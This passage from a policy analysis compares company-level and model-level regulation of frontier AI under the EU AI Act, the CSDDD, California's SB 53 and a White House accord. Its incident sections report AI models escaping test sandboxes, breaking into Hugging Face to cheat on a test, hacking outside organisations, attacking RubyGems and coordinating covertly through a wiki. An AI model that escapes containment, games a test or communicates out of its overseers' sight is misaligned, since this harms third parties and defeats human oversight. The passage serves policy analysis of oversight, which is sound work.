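Company-level law also avoids having to define when a changed model counts as new. A law that requires a report on each new model needs that definition, because developers constantly retrain and combine their models and add tools to them. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a developer report at regular intervals on any dangerous new abilities it has found in any of its systems. The developer would also report major decisions likely to increase capabilities or risk substantially, whatever it calls them.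 The Code's six-monthly updates already work a little like this, although each update concerns a particular model.

### Spending as a trigger

A law that regulates companies still needs a rule for which companies it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the amount is only illustrative.

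They expect such a trigger to need fewer updates than one based on computing power, because leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than leading models. Lawmakers without technical training can also follow a budget more easily than a change in training methods. Caputo (2025) gives a related reason to look beyond computing power, arguing that developers may be moving away from the ever-larger initial training runs that rules based on it depend on.

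A high spending threshold also exempts start-ups and lets regulators concentrate on a few companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. Because the sample wording includes planned spending, a well-funded new company could have duties before it finishes training its first large model.

A developer's annual spending depends on the accounting method, though. If it pays $4 billion for chips that it will use for five years, it has spent $4 billion this year if the full price is counted at once, or $800 million if the price is spread over the five years. Only the first figure is above the threshold, and the sample wording does not say which method to use. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that rules which count only a model's final training run, and not abandoned experiments, would let developers hide much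 of their work from oversight. A spending trigger would need to include those experiments.

Regulators could stop a developer from avoiding the threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries, because existing law already has ways to deal with corporate groups. Banking rules, for example, take account of who controls a company. The CSDDD adds up the figures for a whole group, and it counts agency workers as employees so that a company cannot appear smaller by hiring through an agency. With so few companies at the frontier, a crude attempt at evasion would also be easy to spot.

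### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law sets thresholds for both the model and the company. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

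The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

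A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company tests for dangerous abilities, secures the weights of unreleased models, governs itself and manages the risks of using its models internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

The developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Frontier developers with lower revenue must report incidents and publish basic information about new models, but they do not need a framework.

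Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this mixed approach, in which a model triggers duties that cover the company more widely, as a possible step towards fully company-level law. SB 53 goes only part of the way. Its security provision protects model weights but does not mention training methods, so it would probably not cover the stolen method in their example.

SB 53 also lets the developer decide most of what goes in its framework. The company must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum for outside testing. According to ARI, no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This weakness extends beyond California, since three US states have now passed laws on safety frameworks (ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*).

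### The White House accord

Exactly a year after California enacted SB 53, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

The accord is more purely about the company than SB 53 is. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

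- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find

The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop models from breaking into other systems. Several signatories had recently disclosed that their models had done this during tests.

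The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. By the end of 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they "will aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same day.

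Under this timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor also has no deadline for finishing the work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

| | CSDDD | SB 53 | White House accord |
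|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Very large companies in almost any industry | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | The six companies that signed |
| **Main concern** | Harm to human rights and the environment | Catastrophic incidents involving frontier models | Dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour of frontier models |
| **What they must do** | Find, prevent and remedy harm across the business | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents and risks from internal use | Set up controls, a safety team, an outside audit and a board committee |
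| **Who checks** | National authorities | Office of Emergency Services, which reviews incident reports | The auditor and the board committee |
| **If they fail** | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Civil penalties | No legal penalty |

The accord has the best structure for checking a developer from the inside but the weakest means of making the developer act on the findings. A law that required the same four layers and sent the auditor's report to a regulator would clearly improve on both the accord and SB 53.

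### What the CSDDD lacks as an AI law

The due diligence directive already has several features that supporters of company-level AI law want. It is binding, covers subsidiaries, and can require a company to change its business plan and strategy whether or not any particular model crosses a threshold. But lawmakers wrote it mainly with factories, mines and suppliers in mind, and it has three large gaps as a law on catastrophic AI risk.

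The directive has no technical standards for testing a model or deciding how well a company must guard its research. When the Commission writes its guidelines, it must consult the EU agencies for fundamental rights, the environment and labour, but the directive names no body with expertise in AI or cybersecurity. Independent verifiers need experience in human rights or environmental matters, so an excellent tester of AI systems without that experience would not qualify, though a specialist in factory inspections could.

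The directive also makes no provision for specialist supervisors for AI developers, although it expressly allows member states to use their financial regulators to supervise banks and insurers. A member state may designate more than one authority, so it could still choose one with AI expertise. Finding the staff would be difficult, since even the AI Office's enforcement unit was small this summer. National authorities can ask one another for help, which would be most useful if one or two of them built up expertise in AI.

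The last gap is in **attention to rare disasters**. In the scoping exercise, a company looks for the areas where harm is "most likely to occur and to be most severe". Loss of control over a model could be extremely severe, but a developer may honestly consider it unlikely and give more attention to problems that are both common and serious, such as trauma among its data annotators.

Scoping also relies only on reasonably available information. A developer that has already tested its models for dangerous abilities should use the results, but nothing at this stage requires a developer that hasn't run such tests to start. A careful developer could therefore end up with more to investigate than a careless one. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a similar problem with laws that apply only once a model has shown a dangerous ability, since these give developers a reason not to look for one.

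Guidelines for the AI industry could narrow these gaps by explaining how to test models and how to treat harms that are unlikely but enormous, but they could not give national authorities the staff they need or turn the directive, a human rights law, into a law on AI security. Lawmakers who want company-level AI rules would do better to borrow parts of the directive, such as its coverage of whole corporate groups, and write the technical duties separately.

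### Companies that a size test misses

The most serious objection to company-level law is that a small company can build a dangerous model. The table applies the three size tests to some invented companies:

| Company | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | SB 53 | CSDDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research lab:** spends $2 billion a year on AI research, has no sales, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Lighter duties only | Not covered |
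| **Efficient American developer:** spends $5 billion on AI research, has €2 billion of sales in the EU, trains every model with less than 10^26 operations | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| **Start-up:** spends $300 million on AI research, has $100 million of sales, has trained a capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| **European supermarket chain:** has 100,000 employees and €20 billion of sales, does no AI research | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

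Research spending is the best of these measures for AI. Revenue shows how well a company sells, so it misses a research lab that sells little but could be more dangerous than a company with a popular but unremarkable chatbot. SB 53 requires a company to meet both a revenue test and a computing power test, so it misses a developer that needs little computing power, even if its revenue is high. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

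None of the three tests covers the start-up. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules, because the newest risks, such as sophisticated deception by AI agents, will probably appear at those companies first. If many people come to have dangerous models, they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and they worry that strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty. California's lawmakers likewise acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

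This is a good defence of regulating large developers, but it does not address the start-up. The problem is smaller in the EU because the AI Act's lower threshold of 10^25 operations already covers the start-up's model. The EU could add company-level duties for the largest developers without exempting anyone else.

### Checking a general duty

A regulator can repeat a test of a model, but it is much harder to verify that a company guards its secrets well or listens to its safety staff. A company can have a policy, a trained team and a respected auditor and still be careless. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, argues that verification problems make enforcing rules on frontier AI development fundamentally different from enforcing earlier rules on technologies with both civilian and military uses.

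Regulators could make general duties more specific. For example, a regulator could hire experts to try to steal a decoy file from a developer's most secure network, which would reveal more than reading its security policy. It could also ask for records of every decision in the past year to release a model despite the safety team's objection. The CSDDD already requires companies to keep evidence of their due diligence for at least five years, and SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of what they publish for the same period.

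Under SB 53, a large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its published framework or makes materially misleading statements about following it. These duties would be stronger if developers could not loosen the framework themselves, but a company can drop a safeguard it finds inconvenient if it publishes an explanation.

Developers also need a supervisor that knows the industry. According to Lawfare, the US government is considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. A government agency would supervise it, and companies could appeal to that agency and then to the federal courts. The body could draw on the developers' own experts, whom few regulators can afford to hire. But the companies might write lenient rules for themselves. Careful design can limit this risk, according to Lawfare, but the agency would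 need enough experts of its own to recognise lenient rules and the power to overturn them.

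## Which approach reaches catastrophic AI risk

A catastrophe could start with a model that its developer never releases, a test that goes wrong, or something a customer does. In each case, it matters who must act before the harm, what evidence the regulator gets, and whether the regulator can stop the activity. The due diligence directive's duties don't begin until July 2029, so any assessment of it is partly a forecast. The AI Act had its first practical test in 2026, when several developers' models broke into outside systems.

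### A model the developer never releases

Suppose an American developer trains its best model yet and only ever lets its own staff use it. The model writes code, looks for weaknesses in the company's security and helps design its successor.

Developers already use models internally for some time before releasing them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, and cites METR's estimate that the best internal models are about two months ahead of the best public ones. The main worry about internally deployed models is that they could speed up AI research so much that people no longer understand or control the results.

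The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market by supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On a plain reading, the Act therefore doesn't cover the internal model.

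Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. Pistillo finds this the more persuasive argument for including internal models, because a model is of little use to its developer until it is part of a tool with access to code and computers.

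The best reply is in the same recital, which adds that the duties should "in any case" not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential for offering a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that this exception prevails over the rule about built-in models. Conversely, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat internal use that fails either condition as placing the model on the market.

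A model that screens a public chatbot's conversations for abuse would probably count. A model that only designs the next model is a harder case, because the developer can argue that its current products would work without it. The Commission could reply that the next model is a product too, which would be convincing if the internal model did most of the research, but not if it only saved each engineer a few hours a week.

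Location also matters, and Pistillo thinks it is unclear how courts will read "in the Union". If staff in a Dublin office use the internal model, the developer has probably supplied it for use in the EU. If only staff in California use it, the case for this is much weaker, although the Act also covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU. A developer could avoid much of the argument by keeping the model and its output away from its European offices.

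### What counts as research

The developer might also rely on the Act's two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service only for scientific research. Recital 25 treats product-oriented research differently, but the Act doesn't define either scientific or product-oriented research.

Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law. That law counts experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific research, and scaling up production as product research. By analogy, a model that researchers deliberately train to deceive in order to study deception would be exempt, but a model that finds faster ways to train the next commercial model would not. Pistillo admits that scale is a doubtful guide, since some pure science, such as the work at CERN, is enormous. But scale may not matter much, because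 a frontier model that also fixes bugs in the company's products is not used only for science.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market or a system is in service. The exemption would not cover a developer whose staff use the finished model every day, if that use counts as putting a system into service.

The AI Act could also cover some internal models because of how the Commission's guidelines define a model's life cycle. The Commission considers the cycle to begin with the large pre-training run, when the developer trains the model on a huge amount of data to build its general abilities. It treats anything the developer later makes from that run as the same model, and the duty to assess systemic risk continues throughout the cycle.

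A developer that sells a weakened version of a model and keeps a stronger one from the same training run would therefore seem to have duties for both. A model that comes from a new training run and stays in-house would not be covered on this basis, even if it were far more dangerous. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could disagree.

The guidelines also expect developers to estimate the computing power needed to train a model before the large run starts, so the two-week period for notifying the Commission can begin before training does. A developer that had decided never to release the model could argue that it didn't have to notify the Commission. The AI Office might then not know that the model existed.

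The CSDDD covers a developer's "own operations", which include what its staff do with an unreleased model. It has no exemption for research and does not require a model to be on the market. For a company large enough to be in scope, the directive's wording covers internal use of unreleased models more clearly than the AI Act's does.

The due diligence directive would be much harder to use, though. The national authority would get a yearly statement that might not mention the model, and would have to know enough to ask for more. To stop the model's use, it would have to show that the company had failed to take appropriate measures against harm to people. An authority without staff who can test a frontier model would struggle to show this.

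### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. Stan reports that they used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google have confirmed similar break-ins during tests.

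Other episodes came to light later. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the Commission's response, describes how OpenAI's agents used a wiki as a message board. Researchers also published details of how OpenAI agents in May attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

OpenAI publicly confirmed the wiki episode on 5 September. Two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report about it, but the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks. The confirmation did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which was more serious.

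Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the wiki episode met the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and the agents' conversations on a dormant wiki did no obvious serious damage to property. Hennis notes that the Code of Practice uses a wider category, the "near miss", which does not appear in the Act. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and may have to reassess their Framework or update a Model Report because of them.

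The AI Office might therefore not learn of a near miss until months later, through an updated report. That is a serious gap for catastrophic risk, because the most useful warning is an escape that did little damage. OpenAI was right to report the wiki even if the law did not require it.

### What the Commission asked, and what it could order

According to Cornelißen, the AI Office sent its first formal requests in August to more than 30 companies, mainly ones not yet in informal contact with it, and in September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both. Constantin, citing the same report, writes that the two companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

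In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Much of this concerns the companies' conduct, so a law on models is already producing evidence about the companies that develop them.

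Some lawyers object that the research exemption in Article 2(8) puts testing beyond the Act. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents. Whether the Act covers testing probably depends on whether each model was already on the market. If it was, the exemption no longer applied. If it was not, the Commission could point to the broad view of the life cycle in its guidelines, but these are not binding, and a court would give more weight to the article.

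Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and a test that attacks a real company looks like such testing. A developer would reply that it had planned a laboratory test and that the attack was an accident. But it would be strange for a developer that failed to secure its laboratory to keep an exemption that it would have lost by planning a careful field trial.

On 11 September Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". These measures stop a company from supplying a model in the EU but not from testing it in California. The threat still gives companies some reason to comply because European sales are valuable.

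Cornelißen explains that the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with a developer before ordering it to reduce a risk. During the dialogue, the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission then makes binding. A binding commitment to run dangerous tests only on machines with no route to the internet would do more to prevent another break-in than a recall.

The AI Office has some technical help. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August sets out how developers must give access to their models and how the Commission appoints outside experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, model monitoring and AI that improves itself (European Commission announcement). The panel can decide by simple majority to send an alert, which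 allows the Commission to request information, evaluate a model or ask for measures (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

Under the CSDDD, testing a model is part of a company's own operations whether or not the model is on sale. But the directive protects people and the environment, so a model breaking into a company's servers is not in itself an adverse impact. It could become one if the model reached personal data, because the directive's annex protects privacy. The directive also doesn't require companies to report incidents.

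Due diligence would be most useful before a test agent first escapes. A developer whose due diligence covered its laboratories would have to ask what would happen if an agent got into a hospital's network, and who checks that the test environment is closed. But the developer might never reach these questions through scoping if nothing similar had happened before.

### Harm through a customer's use

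Suppose criminals open ordinary accounts with a chatbot provider and use its model to shut down water plants in several countries. The AI Act fits this case best because the model is on the market and its developer had to assess foreseeable misuse. If the developer signed the Code, it also had to give the AI Office a Model Report.

European authorities can check some of the developer's claims themselves. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can close the criminals' accounts, and the Commission can order the developer to strengthen safeguards or withdraw the model.

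When anyone can download a model, regulators can get evidence more easily because they can test it without permission, but harm is harder to stop because they cannot undo the release. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ENISA and the Commission's research centre are testing Chinese models of this kind alongside American and European systems.

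The CSDDD adds little against criminals, since it could reach their attack only through the developer's own decision to release the model.

The due diligence directive adds more when the developer's customer is a large, careless company. If a big power company lets AI agents run part of its grid and they cause a long blackout, that use is part of the power company's own operations. The developer would probably also be an upstream business partner, so the power company would have to consider the risks of relying on its model. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems may also apply to this use from December 2027, but the Act's duties on systemic risk fall on the developer, not the customer.

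| Case | Law | Who must act before harm | What the regulator receives | Can it stop the activity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unreleased model** | AI Act | The developer, if its internal use counts as placing on the market | Notification and risk documents if the Act applies; otherwise perhaps nothing | Weak hold on use outside the EU |
| | CSDDD | The developer, if large enough | A yearly statement; more on request | Yes in principle, if it can prove a breach |
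| **Escape during a test** | AI Act | The developer, though duties before release are in dispute | Serious incident reports, answers to questions, access to the model | It can order safeguards, but a recall does not end tests abroad |
| | CSDDD | The developer, if large enough | Answers to questions and inspections; no incident reports | Yes in principle, where people are at risk |
| **Customer's attack** | AI Act | The developer | Test results and a Model Report under the Code | Yes for hosted models; no for downloaded copies |
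| | CSDDD | The developer for its release decision; large customers for their own use | A yearly statement; more on request | Little hold on criminals; some on large customers |

### Joining model tests to company-wide duties

The AI Act gives the regulator better evidence, while the CSDDD covers more of what a company does. A hybrid could combine these strengths, and the Code of Practice already does so partly. Its test of acceptable risk applies to a model's development and use as well as its release, and the Model Report must describe how the developer uses the model to build or oversee other models. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among its sources of systemic risk. Signatories must therefore already consider internal use of the models the Act covers.

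The Code's weakness is that a model has to come under the Act first. A better hybrid would combine the Code's tests with the coverage of internal use in California's SB 53. Any developer that had trained a model above a set threshold would have to:

- complete a full assessment before its staff use the model widely, even if it never plans a release
- maintain a company-wide framework that covers the security of its test environments and research methods
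- report near misses to the regulator in confidence
- pause a particular internal use if the regulator orders it

For a model like GPT-4, which stayed in-house for six months, the first duty could bring the full assessment forward by up to that long. However, if most tests took the Code's 20 business days, staff might wait about a month for each major model, and a developer in a close race would resent the delay. The regulator would also be an attractive target for spies, because it would hold details of every leading company's most secret model.

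A hybrid also gives the regulator more to check. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups warn that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' computing power figures and test results. Without that capacity, company-wide duties would mostly produce more declarations that the regulator can't verify.

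The EU also cannot easily enforce a pause inside a laboratory in San Francisco. The developer's home government is better placed to do that, while the EU can set conditions for access to its market. Uuk notes that Virkkunen is raising the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and that the open letter supports the international Technology Stability Board proposed by Canada.

The Commission could take a smaller step without new legislation. Its guidelines could state that using one model to build or supervise another model that is on sale counts as "essential" to a product. Developers would then know before the next incident that the Commission considers much of their internal use subject to the Act, though a court might disagree.

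### Evidence that could settle the question

The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic will be the first real test of whether the AI Act can deal with dangers inside a laboratory. If the Commission orders the companies to change how they run tests and the courts uphold the order, the Act will have proved that it can, and the case for a separate company-level law will be weaker. If a court holds that Article 2(8) exempts these tests, EU lawmakers will need either a narrower exemption or duties that do not depend on a model's release.

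A ruling that building a successor is a "purely internal" process would also favour company-level law, because developers could then keep their most capable models outside the Act by keeping them in-house. So would a decision by a national authority under the CSDDD to treat an unsafe test or release as a failure in the company's own operations. No such decision can come before 2029. If an authority tried and failed because it lacked technical evidence, that would strengthen the case for the AI Office.

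Incident data could help sooner, if developers recorded what would have prevented each escape. Anthropic's misconfiguration suggests a problem with the company's procedures. The Hugging Face break-in concerns both model testing and company procedures, because a test can measure a model's hacking skill, but the company is responsible for containing the model. Model-level law would look weak if most harmful models turned out to have passed competent tests. If they had failed and managers had used them anyway, the company would be at fault.

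Publicly known incidents are a poor sample because outsiders notice when a model enters their systems but don't see an unreleased model altering its developer's own code. The number of tests also matters, since three escapes in 1,000 runs would be far more alarming than three in 10 million. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had. It should also ask how many tests they ran and how many near misses involved unreleased models.
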